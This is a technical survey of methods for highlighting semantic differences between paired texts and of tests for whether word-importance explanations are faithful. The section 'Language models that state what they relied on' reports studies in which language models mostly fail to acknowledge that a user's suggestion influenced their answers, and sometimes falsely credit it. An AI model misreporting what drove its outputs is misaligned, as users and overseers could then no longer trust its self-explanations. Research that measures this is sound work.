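Vamvas and Sennrich (2023), in *Towards Unsupervised Recognition of Token-level Semantic Differences in Related Documents*, tried to find differences in meaning without training on labelled examples. Their best method, now called DiffAlign, encodes each text separately, so every token has a vector h that depends only on its own text. The score of token aᵢ in text A depends on its closest match in text B:

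diff(aᵢ) = 1 − maxⱼ cos(h(aᵢ), h(bⱼ))

A word made up of several tokens gets the average of their scores. In the pair "Nice sweater!" and "Great news!", the first words mean roughly the same thing, so the method should mark only "sweater" and "news". The cosines in the table are invented.

| | great | news |
|---|---|---|
| **nice** | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| **sweater** | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The closest match for "nice" is "great", with a cosine of 0.85, so "nice" scores 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. The closest match for "sweater" is "news", with a cosine of only 0.35, so "sweater" scores 0.65. The same calculation on the columns gives 0.15 for "great" and 0.65 for "news". With a cutoff of 0.5, the display correctly marks "sweater" and "news".

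To test the method, Vamvas and Sennrich used headlines and image captions in which annotators had matched phrases across the texts and rated each pair's similarity from 0 to 5. They converted each rating into a difference label of 1 − rating/5. The annotators had rated opposites as fairly similar (in one example, "higher" and "lower" received a 4), so the researchers relabelled opposites as complete differences.

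DiffAlign's scores had a rank correlation of 64.4 with these labels, on a scale where 100 is perfect. A second method, which masks a word and checks whether the other text helps a language model guess it, reached 51.2. A third, which deletes a word and measures how much the similarity of the two texts changes, reached 29.6. On longer documents with reordered sentences, many paraphrases and a second language, the three methods' correlations fell to 33.5, 24.9 and 4.0, respectively.

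The deletion method is the only one of the three that measures how words affect a similarity score, yet it agreed least with the human labels. This may be partly because the method, as a shortcut, drops a word's vector without re-encoding the shortened text. Re-encoding it raised the correlation from 29.6 to 42.4 on the sentence pairs. Deleting "sweater" also leaves "news" without a counterpart, so the texts still differ.

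DiffAlign describes the texts, and its formula doesn't include the output of any other model. If a developer uses it to explain an NLI classifier, the colours will be the same whether the classifier predicts contradiction or entailment, and whether it compares "guitar" with "banjo" or ignores the premise.

DiffAlign does not explain a Siamese encoder's similarity score, even when both use the same vectors, because the encoder compares averages of those vectors. Integrated Jacobians do break down that score. DiffAlign does explain ColBERT's score, because ColBERT adds up the best match for each query token. If ColBERT's vectors have length 1, a query token's DiffAlign score is exactly how far that token falls short of a perfect match.

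Word order causes another problem. Vamvas and Sennrich point out that it is unclear which words to highlight in "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Both texts contain the same words in a different order.

### Real documents in four languages

In *SwissGov-RSD*, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025) tested difference highlighting on real documents. They collected 224 pages from Swiss government websites, each in English, German, French and Italian, and compared the English version with each of the others. The versions average around 400 words and sometimes differ because of translation choices or missed updates. For example, one German page has a paragraph about emergency calls that the English page lacks.

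For each language pair, two computational linguistics students marked phrases that differed in meaning. They scored each difference from 1, for an unimportant detail, to 5, for completely different content, and unmarked text counted as 0. On 25 documents that both students annotated, their labels had a rank correlation of 56.1 for German, 43.6 for French and 65.1 for Italian. The German figure had been 9.4 before Wastl and colleagues replaced one set of annotations.

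They compared DiffAlign, using 12 encoders, with language models and with ModernBERT, a newer BERT-style encoder. The language models were either given three examples in the prompt or fine-tuned on the task. The table shows some of the rank correlations with the human labels. The synthetic documents are an extended version of the Vamvas and Sennrich test set, and the trained systems learned from the training part of the same data.

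| System | Synthetic: German | French | Italian | Real: German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAlign with XLM-R | 44.9 | 45.2 | 44.9 | 19.2 | 10.0 | 23.4 |
| DiffAlign with LaBSE | 40.6 | 42.3 | 45.3 | 20.6 | 8.2 | 25.6 |
| DiffAlign with Qwen3-Embedding 8B | 40.9 | 40.1 | 41.4 | 19.3 | 12.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1 405B, three examples | 29.2 | 29.3 | 26.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | 7.4 |
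| GPT-4o, three examples | 43.0 | 40.5 | 42.5 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 81.6 | 79.9 | 78.2 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned on English–Italian | 59.2 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 7.5 | 4.8 | 12.4 |

Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini was by far the best system on the synthetic documents but almost useless on the real ones. Wastl and colleagues suspect that it learned patterns specific to the synthetic data. The real documents are also longer, cover different subjects and contain a smaller share of differences.

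The language models had to write a score for every token, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote the wrong number of scores for 7.4% of the real texts. These errors are too rare to explain most of the drop. The language models also tended to miss differences near the ends of documents. The language models tested on the real documents date from 2024, so newer models may do better.

DiffAlign needed no training on the task and performed best, but its highest correlation was only 25.6. The XLM-R and LaBSE versions also had an easier task, because these encoders accept only short inputs and the researchers had to split the documents. Difference highlighting is therefore unreliable on real documents in two languages, even as a description of the texts.

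### Dissimilar spans and the replacement method

Lozano and colleagues worked with single English sentences, a much easier setting. They call the task dissimilar span detection, where a span is a run of neighbouring words. Their dataset has 1,000 sentence pairs. A language model rewrote parts of the first sentence in each pair to produce the second. People then corrected the results and labelled each rewritten span as equivalent or different in meaning. The 1,296 span pairs are split evenly between the two labels. In a check on 100 sentence pairs, six new annotators agreed well on the labels (a kappa of 0.87) and somewhat less on where the spans begin and end (0.74).

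The LIME and SHAP variants explain the dissimilarity between an encoder's vectors for the two sentences. They score each token of the second sentence, mark those above a cutoff and join adjacent marked tokens into spans.

The replacement method copies phrases from the first sentence into the second and measures how much the similarity rises. For example, the sentences "the bird flies fast over the hill" and "the car rides fast over the hill" have a similarity of 0.6. Replacing "the car rides" with "the bird flies" makes them identical, so the similarity rises to 1.0, a gain of 0.4. The method tries phrases of every length in every position and credits each gain to all the words it replaced. It then combines a word's gains g₁, g₂, … gₙ, ordered from the shortest phrases to the longest:

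score = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ / i

Dividing by i gives longer phrases less weight. To simplify, take only the best gain for phrases of one, two and three words, and suppose that replacing "car" alone gains 0.25 (an invented number). Replacing "car rides" already makes the sentences identical, so the gains for "car" are 0.25, 0.4 and 0.4, and its score is

(0.25 + 0.4/2 + 0.4/3)/3 ≈ 0.19.

The gains for "the" are 0, 0.25 and 0.4, which give a score of about 0.09. "The" is the same in both sentences, but it gets nearly half the score of "car" because it belongs to phrases that contain the differences. With a low cutoff, the method could therefore highlight too many words. In one pair of stock-market headlines, a version of the method highlighted the entire second sentence.

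The table shows how well the highlights matched the human labels. For pairs without a difference in meaning, the correct answer is to highlight nothing.

| Method | F1, pairs with a difference | F1, pairs without | F1, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.223 | 0.782 | 0.463 |
| SHAP | 0.313 | 0.434 | 0.366 |
| Replacement, small encoder | 0.423 | 0.529 | 0.469 |
| Replacement, large encoder | 0.459 | 0.666 | 0.547 |
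| RoBERTa trained on the task | 0.574 | 0.838 | 0.690 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four examples | 0.640 | 0.895 | 0.750 |
| Highlight nothing | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.429 |
| Highlight every word missing from the other sentence | 0.542 | 0.003 | 0.311 |

The paper reports SHAP's F1 on pairs with a difference as both 0.131 and 0.313, but only 0.313 is consistent with SHAP's overall score.

Highlighting every missing word beat LIME, SHAP and replacement on pairs with a real difference. It failed almost completely on pairs without one, because it also marks harmless rewordings such as "eighties". Overall, LIME was barely better than highlighting nothing, and SHAP was worse. With the same encoder, the whole evaluation took 11 minutes for replacement and 33 hours for LIME.

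The encoder may be the cause of a low F1 here, because a faithful method should leave "destroyed" uncoloured if the word barely affects the encoder's output. Lozano and colleagues acknowledge that such methods depend on how sensitive the encoder is to differences in meaning. RoBERTa and Claude learned or followed the human definition of a difference, so their better highlights don't show which words affected the encoder.

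The replacement highlights were still useful for detecting paraphrases. Lozano and colleagues first labelled a pair a paraphrase if its similarity was above a cutoff. When they also required that the method find no differing spans, accuracy rose from 72.0% to 80.8% with one encoder and from 79.5% to 86.8% with another.

### Using replacement to test a decision

Replacement can also test whether a difference that another method highlighted affected a model's decision. *LEMON* (Barlaug, 2021) used a similar idea for entity matching, the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as a product listed by two shops. Most pairs don't match, and a confident model scores them near zero. Deleting a word from one of these pairs barely changes the score, so every word looks unimportant.

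Barlaug copies words from one record into the other and measures how much the match score rises. If one record describes the "Pro" version of a phone and the other describes the ordinary version, adding "Pro" to the second record should raise the score. In a user study, people saw an explanation and then tried to edit the records to change the model's prediction. For non-matches, they succeeded 49% of the time with these explanations and 15% with LIME's. This test gives better evidence than asking people whether an explanation looks right, because the model determines whether an edit succeeds. But the method differs from LIME in other ways, so copying may not account for the whole improvement.

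For a sentence pair, the test has four steps:

1. Choose a highlighted difference and another difference of similar length that the interface did not highlight.
2. Replace the highlighted phrase in one text with its counterpart from the other, and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Run the model under study on the edited pair and record how far the probability of the predicted label falls.
4. Do the same for the difference that was not highlighted, and compare the two falls.

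This test uses the same calculation as comprehensiveness but swaps words instead of deleting them. For a similarity model, the result is the rise in similarity. In the first example of this section, swapping "destroyed" for "restored" raised the similarity by 0.04, while swapping "eighties" for "1980s" raised it by 0.25. A highlight on "restored" and "destroyed" would therefore fail the test, even though it correctly shows where the meaning differs.

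The comparison matters because every swap makes the texts more alike. If a model only measures word overlap, its output would change about as much for the other swap as for the highlighted one. Averaging over many pairs also makes the result depend less on which phrase the developer chose for comparison.

A language model can suggest an edit itself, but the developer still has to try it. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to match records, score the words by importance and propose an edit that would reverse their answer. On average, at most 5% of the words in the proposed edits were among those the same model had scored highest, so the scores, the edits or both must often have been wrong or incomplete as explanations.

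### Limits of the replacement test

Some swaps produce broken text. The replacement method tries every position, so it can turn the sentence about the car into "the car the bird flies the hill". A developer testing a few differences can check the grammar by hand. Barlaug tries several positions for each copied word and keeps the one with the highest match score, which can exaggerate the effect. Swapping between languages is even harder, since it would put English phrases into a German page. A paragraph that appears in only one version has no counterpart to swap.

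The test can also miss important differences when there are several at once. In the running example, the premise is "a man playing an electric guitar on stage", and both the instrument and the place differ. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Hypothesis | Remaining differences | Probability of contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| a man playing banjo on the floor | instrument, place | 0.92 |
| a man playing guitar on the floor | place | 0.88 |
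| a man playing banjo on stage | instrument | 0.90 |
| a man playing guitar on stage | none | 0.03 |

As in the OR model, either difference is enough for a contradiction. Each swap alone lowers the probability by 0.04 or less, but swapping both lowers it by 0.89. Checking every combination soon takes too much computation as the number of differences grows. Teofili and colleagues describe MINUN, which searches for the shortest series of edits that changes the prediction by making one record more like the other. For this pair, it should find that both swaps are necessary.

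A changed prediction is often correct, because the swap may change the right answer. If the premise is "a man playing guitar" and the hypothesis is "a man playing banjo", replacing "banjo" with "guitar" makes the texts identical, and the model should switch to entailment. But a model that relied only on the word "banjo" in the hypothesis, without comparing it to the premise, would also switch.

As with the rewritten premise suggested earlier, making the swap in the premise can expose the shortcut. The table gives invented probabilities of contradiction.

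| Edit | Model that compares instruments | Model that reacts to "banjo" in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Replace "banjo" with "guitar" in the hypothesis | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Replace "guitar" with "banjo" in the premise | 0.04 | 0.92 |

A model that relies on word overlap would still pass, since both swaps make the texts identical. To check for this, the developer can swap words that differ but mean the same thing, such as "eighties" for "1980s". This increases the overlap without changing the right answer, so a large change in the output would suggest that the model is reacting to the wording.

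## Tests of whether highlighted words drove the output

The replacement test checks one difference in one sentence pair. Other tests evaluate a whole ranking of words, or a scoring method over thousands of pairs. Any of these tests can pass a bad explanation or fail a good one.

### Deletion curves and degradation scores

Comprehensiveness removes one fixed set of words. A deletion curve removes words step by step, starting with the highest score, and tracks the probability of the predicted label. If the ranking is good, the curve falls early. A second curve starts with the lowest score and should stay high until almost nothing is left. The degradation score is the average gap between the two curves:

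D = (1/K) Σₖ [pₖ(lowest first) − pₖ(highest first)]

Here pₖ is the probability after step k, and K is the number of steps. The table gives invented values for the 15-word running example.

| Words deleted | Highest first | Lowest first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| 9 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

The degradation score is 1.75 / 4, or about 0.44. A random ranking scores zero on average, because its first k and last k words are both random sets of the same size. This gives the score a fixed chance baseline, which comprehensiveness lacks.

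The degradation score can still mislead. If a model labels nearly every damaged pair a contradiction, neither curve falls for the running example, and even a perfect ranking scores close to zero. For entailed pairs, deleting premise words usually does more damage than deleting hypothesis words, so a method that always ranked premise words first could score well without using any information from the model.

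### Random words of equal number

Deleting four highlighted words may lower the probability a lot only because deleting any four words would. The control is to delete other sets of the same size. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, turn this control into a statistical test for each input. They keep the top-scoring 20% of tokens, delete or replace the rest, and measure how much of the prediction survives:

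R = [p(kept words) − p(empty input)] / [p(whole input) − p(empty input)]

In the earlier example, the invented probabilities were 0.85 for the highlighted words, 0.92 for the whole pair and 0.33 for two blank texts, so R is (0.85 − 0.33) / (0.92 − 0.33), or 0.88. Subtracting the blank-text probability corrects for a model that favours one label by default. R becomes unstable when the whole pair and the blank texts get nearly the same probability.

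They then calculate R for 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the highlight beats, and the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (50 + 1).

In Basu and Chakraborty's film-review example, the highlighted words "gorgeous" and "seductive" beat 46 of the 50 comparison sets. They call this 92% win rate strong faithfulness, but p is 5/51, or about 0.10. A high win rate for one highlight is fairly weak evidence, and averages over hundreds of inputs are more informative.

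For sentence pairs, the random control sets should take as many words from each text as the highlight does, because deleting words from the premise has a different effect from deleting words from the hypothesis. Random sets contain many articles and prepositions, so a method that always picked nouns might beat them on any model. Comparing highlighted nouns with random nouns would be a harder test.

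### Why deletion and infill disagree

Basu and Chakraborty tested attention weights and gradients on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 examples from each of four English datasets. When they deleted the unhighlighted tokens, the highlighted words had a win rate below 50% against random words in 18 of the 56 combinations of method, model and dataset. Gradients accounted for 14 of the 18. Another eight combinations had win rates between 50% and 55%, which they call near-random. Nearly half of the combinations therefore gave little or no evidence that the scores identified words that drove the output.

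"Worse than random" is too strong for some of these results. Half of the 18 were within five points of 50%, roughly the margin of error in the paper's intervals. Only two of the 18 came from e-SNLI, both with gradients.

Retrieval infill, the second way of removing words, replaces each unhighlighted token with one from another example, excluding tokens that signal a label. The table compares the two methods for attention weights on e-SNLI.

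| Model | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 71.1% | 67.5% |
| LFM2 2.6B | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| GPT-2 | 64.0% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 63.7% | 65.5% |

For Llama 3.2, the same highlights score very well under deletion but worse than random under infill. Its gradient scores were nearly the same under both tests (83.7% and 83.4%), so infill does not lower every result for that model.

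Deletion and infill damage the input differently. Deleting all but 20% of a 15-word pair leaves three words, so the model's answer may depend on how it handles very short texts. Infill preserves the length, but the new words can also affect the answer, and the result is still unrealistic text, such as "gorgeous a seductive an" in the film-review example. On long film reviews, infill usually gave the higher win rate (91.8% against 71.3% for Llama 3.2 with attention), probably because deleting most of a long review does more damage than filling it with other words.

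Infill can also create a conflict between the two sentences in a pair, for example by putting "beach" in the premise and "indoors" in the hypothesis. A list of excluded label words cannot prevent this, because neither word signals a conflict alone.

Across the 28 comparisons with attention weights, switching from deletion to infill moved five results across the 55% threshold. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating the difference between them as uncertainty. This is sensible, although deletion and infill both break the text, and their results can agree for the wrong reason.

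Basu and Chakraborty also tested BERT on 417 e-SNLI pairs with LIME, integrated gradients, attention and plain gradients. None of the four methods produced a highlight that was significantly better than random, but the test may have been too coarse to detect a difference. With the 100 random sets they used for BERT, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. They correct for running many tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a threshold of 0.10. If they applied it across the 417 pairs, either no highlights or at least 42 (about 10%) would count as significant. All 20 significance rates they report for BERT are either 0% or above 11%, which fits this explanation.

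### Training the model on the test's perturbations

The choice between deletion and infill matters because the models never learned what a missing word means. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make this part of their definition of faithfulness, which has two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of a change to the input, within a stated tolerance.
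- **Validity:** the model has trained on the kind of changed input that the test uses, or its training has explicitly prepared it for such inputs.

By this standard, deletion and masking tests are invalid for most NLI classifiers. BERT's pretraining included mask tokens, but ordinary fine-tuning on NLI uses only intact sentence pairs.

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, and their own model, Steerling-8B, is designed to meet the requirement. It learns by reconstructing text with randomly masked tokens, so a masked word is a normal input. A word's score is how much the output's logit (its value before conversion to a probability) falls when the word is masked.

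Their requirement would remove a source of error but not the problem of redundant words. A model that handles gaps well can infer much of what is missing. If "electric" is enough to suggest a guitar, masking "guitar" may change the output little, even though the model uses "guitar" when it is present.

Agreement also depends on which changes the test includes. In the earlier AND model, the leave-one-out scores match the effects of single deletions exactly, because the method calculates them from those deletions, but their sum is twice the effect of deleting both words. A test of agreement for sentence pairs should therefore include joint deletions.

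F-Fidelity fine-tunes the model on perturbed inputs before testing it. Basu and Chakraborty object that the results then describe the fine-tuned model. An auditor usually needs to know about the deployed model.

### Retraining after removal

Retraining tests use a new model instead of the one being explained. The developer removes the highlighted words from every training and test pair, trains a new model on what is left, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after words were removed at random. Because the new model was trained on pairs with missing words, unfamiliar input can't explain a fall in accuracy. A large fall shows that the highlighted words carried information that the remaining words could not replace.

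A small fall is harder to interpret, because the original model may have relied on "guitar" and "banjo" while the new one learned to use "stage" and "floor". In that case, the score was right about the original model but still fails the test.

Gaps left by removed words can also reveal the label. Suppose a scoring method highlights words in both texts for contradictions but only in the hypothesis for neutral pairs. After removal, the new model could recognize neutral pairs by their intact premises, so its accuracy would stay high even though the important words were gone. Removing the same number of words from each text in every pair would reduce this leak, but it would test a slightly different highlight.

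Retraining works better for comparing methods across a dataset than for checking a single prediction. Even then, it may not distinguish between them, as Pham and colleagues found when they compared deletion with realistic replacements on film reviews.

### Planted cues

Nobody knows the correct highlight for natural text, but a developer can create test cases with a known answer by adding a cue to the training data. For example, the developer could add the nonsense word "zib" only to the hypotheses of contradictions, train a model, and then add "zib" to entailed test pairs. If the prediction switches to contradiction, the model uses the cue, and a faithful method should rank "zib" first.

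The check on entailed pairs is essential. Without it, a low score for "zib" might be correct, because the model might have ignored the word.

A single planted word tests only whether a method can find a shortcut. To test for relations, the developer could put "zib" or "dap" in each text and make the label depend on whether the two markers differ. Suppose the probability of contradiction is 0.9 when they differ, 0.3 when they match, and 0.6 when at least one is hidden. For a pair with different markers, each has a Shapley value of

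½(0.6 − 0.6) + ½(0.9 − 0.6) = 0.15.

A method that scores single words can pass the test by ranking both markers first, but its highlight won't show that the difference between them matters. A method that scores word pairs should give an interaction of 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.3.

Planted cues are usually easier to find than natural evidence, because they are rare words with a strong and simple effect. A method that fails to find them is unreliable, but success gives less reason to trust the method on a pair where the evidence is spread over several ordinary words.

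Basu and Chakraborty tried a related check without planting anything. In four film reviews, gradients ranked words such as "a" above the adjectives, and the highlights had a win rate of 0% under both deletion and infill. They treat these reviews as cases with a known outcome, but the main reason to expect failure was that the highlighted words looked irrelevant to a person. A faithfulness test should avoid relying on that kind of judgement.

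### Consistency across inputs and models

If a model treats two similar pairs in the same way, their highlights should also be similar. In the running example, a developer could replace "man" with "woman" in both texts. If the three label probabilities barely change but the highest-scoring words change, the importance scores may be unstable.

A method that always highlighted the nouns would pass a consistency test, whatever the model did. A faithful method can also fail the test, because a model may reach the same probabilities for different reasons.

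The wording of a prompt can affect how well highlights score as much as the sentence pair does. On e-SNLI with GPT-2, Basu and Chakraborty found that gradient highlights had a win rate of 14.7% with one prompt and 68.6% with another. Both sets of highlights come from a model that could hardly do the task, since GPT-2 labelled only 31% and 34% of the pairs correctly with these prompts, about the same as guessing among three labels.

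Madsen and colleagues point out that equally accurate models can have contradictory explanations, so different highlights from two models are weaker evidence of an error.

The opposite comparison, between a trained model and a copy with its last layer randomised, is more useful for finding errors. Randomising that layer destroys what the model learned about the task, so the scores should change. If they don't, they reflect the text or the encoder rather than the decision. DiffAlign would fail this check for an NLI classifier.

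### Agreement with human highlights

Comparing a highlight with the words people marked tests only its plausibility, not its faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between the two on e-SNLI. They measured plausibility by a highlight's overlap with the human highlight, and faithfulness by its win rate against random words. For attention and gradient highlights on GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral, all six correlations were between −0.02 and 0.04.

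Each comparison used 351 to 493 pairs, enough to reliably detect a correlation of about 0.14, so a weaker link may exist. The win rate is also an imperfect measure, and noise in it would push the correlation towards zero. Still, these results give developers no evidence that choosing a method for its agreement with people would make its highlights more faithful.

### Single words, word pairs and phrase pairs

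In a 2025 study that is now a chapter of Sun's thesis, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein used several of these tests to compare three types of explanation: single words, pairs of words from different texts, and pairs of phrases. They scored each type with Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients, or the closest equivalent for pairs. They built the phrase pairs by grouping the word-pair scores with the Louvain algorithm, as in the work on SpanEx.

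They fine-tuned BERT and BART, an encoder-decoder network, on SNLI and on the fact-checking dataset FEVER. They took 4,000 examples from each training, development and test set. Two models, two datasets and three scoring methods give 12 comparisons between the types.

A fair comparison of explanation types has to account for length, because the top single-word explanation contains one word, the top word pair contains two, and the top phrase pair may contain six. Sun therefore counted the words in the top phrase pairs for each input and removed or kept the same number of words when testing the other types. A random baseline removed as many words as the phrase pairs contained on average.

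The study measures four properties:

- **Faithfulness:** comprehensiveness is how often the predicted label changes after removal, and sufficiency is how often the label stays the same when only the selected words remain. Higher is better for both, unlike the probability drop that DeYoung and colleagues use for sufficiency.
- **Agreement with human annotations:** how early the words or relations that people marked appear in the ranking.
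- **Simulatability:** how much better a second model predicts the first model's labels when its input includes the explanation. The measure is the gain in F1 over a second model that sees no explanations.
- **Complexity:** the entropy of the scores after they have been scaled to add up to 1. Four pieces with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94, while four equal shares have 1.39. Lower entropy means a simpler explanation.

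| Property | Which type did best |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | single words in 7 of 12 comparisons, word pairs in the other 5 |
| Sufficiency | phrase pairs |
| Agreement on marked words | phrase pairs and word pairs, ahead of single words |
| Agreement on marked relations | phrase pairs, ahead of word pairs |
| Simulatability | phrase pairs |
| Complexity | phrase pairs and single words, both simpler than word pairs |

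On comprehensiveness, single words and phrase pairs always beat the random baseline. Word pairs mostly did worse than random when the scores came from integrated gradients. Attention gave the best single-word scores for BERT, and Shapley values gave the best for BART.

Phrase pairs probably scored worse on comprehensiveness because they include words that contribute little, such as "on" and "the". The test removes the same number of words for every highlight type, so these words take the place of ones that matter more. They may help sufficiency by leaving the model with more natural fragments.

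The faithfulness results don't show whether the connections between words are real. The test deletes a word pair by deleting both words, so a single-word list containing "guitar" and "banjo" would get the same result as the pair guitar–banjo. Checking a connection requires an additional method, such as the interaction term or the half-random removals from SpanEx.

Simulatability has a different loophole, which Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional highlighter also exploits. The second model receives the explanations during testing, so it could learn patterns in how the scoring method places highlights. If neutral pairs usually had highlights only in the hypothesis, the position of the highlights would help predict the label even if the wrong words were highlighted.

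### Intervening inside a cross-encoder

All of these tests change the text. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) changed the models' computation instead of the text. They studied three models that rank passages for a query: MiniLM and MonoBERT-base, with 12 layers each, and MonoBERT-large, with 24. They set the attention weights between chosen parts of the input to zero, from the first layer up to some later one, and measured how much ranking quality remained.

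When Vast and colleagues blocked all attention among the query and passage words in every layer, the rankings became about as bad as random ones on the type of data used in training. This suggests that the models need information to pass between words. But the block also stops information from passing between words within the same text, so the result doesn't isolate comparison between the texts. On other kinds of data, both MonoBERT models kept part of their performance. Vast and colleagues suspect that the classification marker had picked up some of the matches itself.

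They also trained masks that hide as much attention as possible while preserving the rankings. Together with gradient scores for the models' internal parts, the masks suggest that query and passage words exchange information in the early and middle layers, and that the results then gather in the query words. The classification marker appears to collect these results only in the last few layers. A map of the marker's attention in an early layer would therefore miss most of the evidence.

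Vast and colleagues compared each attention head on relevant and irrelevant passages to find the heads that detect matches. Some heads concentrate on identical words when a passage is relevant, while others connect different words, apparently by meaning. In MonoBERT-large, the two most distinctive heads no longer stood out when the irrelevant passages shared many words with the query, so those heads seem to respond to word overlap even when a passage is irrelevant.

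For an NLI model, the corresponding intervention would block attention between the premise and hypothesis but leave attention within each text. If the model still predicted contradiction, that prediction would not have required words in one text to attend directly to words in the other. The model could still have compared the texts through the classification marker, which attends to both.

Internal interventions can mislead in the same way as deletions. Training randomly drops individual attention weights but doesn't block attention between whole parts of the input, so the model may react to such a block in ways that have little to do with how it normally ranks passages. Information can also travel by unexpected routes. When MiniLM's marker could attend only to itself in every layer, the model still kept about 80% of its ranking quality, which Vast and colleagues take as a sign of an information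 leak in their setup. With such a leak, a developer could see only a small drop in quality and wrongly conclude that the blocked connections were unimportant.

### Language models that state what they relied on

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models accurately report what influenced their answers. They gave eleven frontier models questions with a user's suggestion attached, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure". Each model had to end its answer with a line naming any supplied information it had relied on, or "none".

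To test whether the suggestion mattered, they asked the same question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and at most once in the four attempts without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model rejected the suggestion, or gave the suggested answer at least three times without it. They left out the cases in between.

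A model can then make two errors. It can fail to mention a suggestion that influenced its answer (an omission), or credit one that made no difference (a false attribution). The table shows how often each error occurred for six of the models on 1,708 trivia and misconception questions.

| Model | Omissions | False attributions | Influential cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 29% | 65% | 282 |
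| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 23% | 270 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69% | 7% | 396 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 83% | 4% | 207 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 2% | 126 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 0% | 184 |

Nine of the eleven models omitted the suggestion's influence in 69–99% of the cases where it mattered. GPT-5 mini omitted it least often, but credited the suggestion almost as often when it had no effect. The average of each model's accuracy on influential and non-influential cases ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

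Some of the influence labels must be wrong, because the model's answers vary by chance. Suppose a model gives answer X half the time whether or not the user suggests it. The chance that it gives X with the suggestion and at most once in four tries without it is 0.5 × 5/16, or about 16%. In those cases, the test would wrongly label the answer as influenced by the suggestion. Such errors matter most when the model is unsure, and they can't plausibly account for omission rates of 90%.

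Training can improve a model's statements about what influenced its answer. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own answers, changing only the final line to match the measured influence. Omissions fell from 100% to 14%, but false attributions rose from 1% to 14%. When they instead trained the model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning, it learned to do that, but the line shown to users stayed at chance level.

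These experiments concern whole suggestions in question answering, so the rates may differ for words in sentence pairs, but the same design can be used. If a language model outputs "guitar" and "banjo" as the words it relied on, a developer can edit those words, run the model several times and count both kinds of error. The test would still miss redundant evidence, because it counts a word as non-influential if the word supports an answer the model would have given anyway.

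### Diagnosing the guitar and banjo highlight

The highlight in the running example marks "guitar" in the premise and "a", "man" and "banjo" in the hypothesis. Four tests can help a developer decide whether the highlight reflects a relation between the sentences, a shortcut or a wrong importance score.

The random-word control deletes the four highlighted words and compares the fall in the probability of contradiction with the fall from deleting other sets of one premise word and three hypothesis words. There are only 8 × 35 = 280 such sets, including the highlighted one, so a developer can run them all. The next test blanks the premise. The joint-deletion test calculates the interaction term for the two instrument words from four runs, which include both words, only the first, only the second, and neither. The last test replaces "banjo" with "guitar" in the hypothesis. Since the place also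 differs, the developer needs a second version that also changes "on the floor" to "on stage".

| Test | Outcome | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random-word control | The highlight causes one of the largest falls | A relation or a shortcut |
| | The fall is ordinary | A wrong score, unless other words supply the same evidence |
| Blanked premise | The model still predicts contradiction | A shortcut in the hypothesis |
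| | The prediction changes | A relation, or a shortcut that needs both texts |
| Joint deletion | Each instrument matters mainly when the other is present | A relation |
| | Only "banjo" matters, or the two effects simply add up | A shortcut based on separate words |
| | Only deleting both lowers the probability | Two separate cues, unless "electric" stands in for "guitar" |
| | No deletion lowers the probability | A wrong score for the instruments, or a conflict of place that is enough alone |
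| Replacement, with the places matched | The model stops predicting contradiction | A relation, or a shortcut based on "banjo" or word overlap |
| | The model still predicts contradiction | A shortcut elsewhere in the hypothesis |

In the earlier invented example, deleting the four highlighted words lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.40. Suppose nine of the other 279 sets lower it at least as much. The highlighted set is then among the top 10 of 280, so the scores are unlikely to be completely wrong.

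With the premise blanked, the model gives contradiction a probability of 0.60, which suggests that it uses a cue in the hypothesis. Deleting words jointly gives an interaction term of 0.25, which suggests that the model also uses a relation between those words.

Replacing the instrument words instead of deleting them casts some doubt on that result. The probability is 0.88 with "guitar" in both texts, but 0.50 with both instruments deleted. The places conflict in both cases, so much of the drop after deletion probably comes from the broken sentences. When the instrument and the place both match, the probability is 0.03.

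A cue in the hypothesis could still explain this drop, because the edit removes "banjo" and "floor". To test this, the developer can keep the hypothesis and rewrite the premise as "a guy is sitting on the ground and strumming a banjo". If the probability of contradiction falls to 0.06, the cue does not decide the label when a premise is present. Word overlap is also an unlikely explanation, because this premise shares four words with the hypothesis, as many as the original did.

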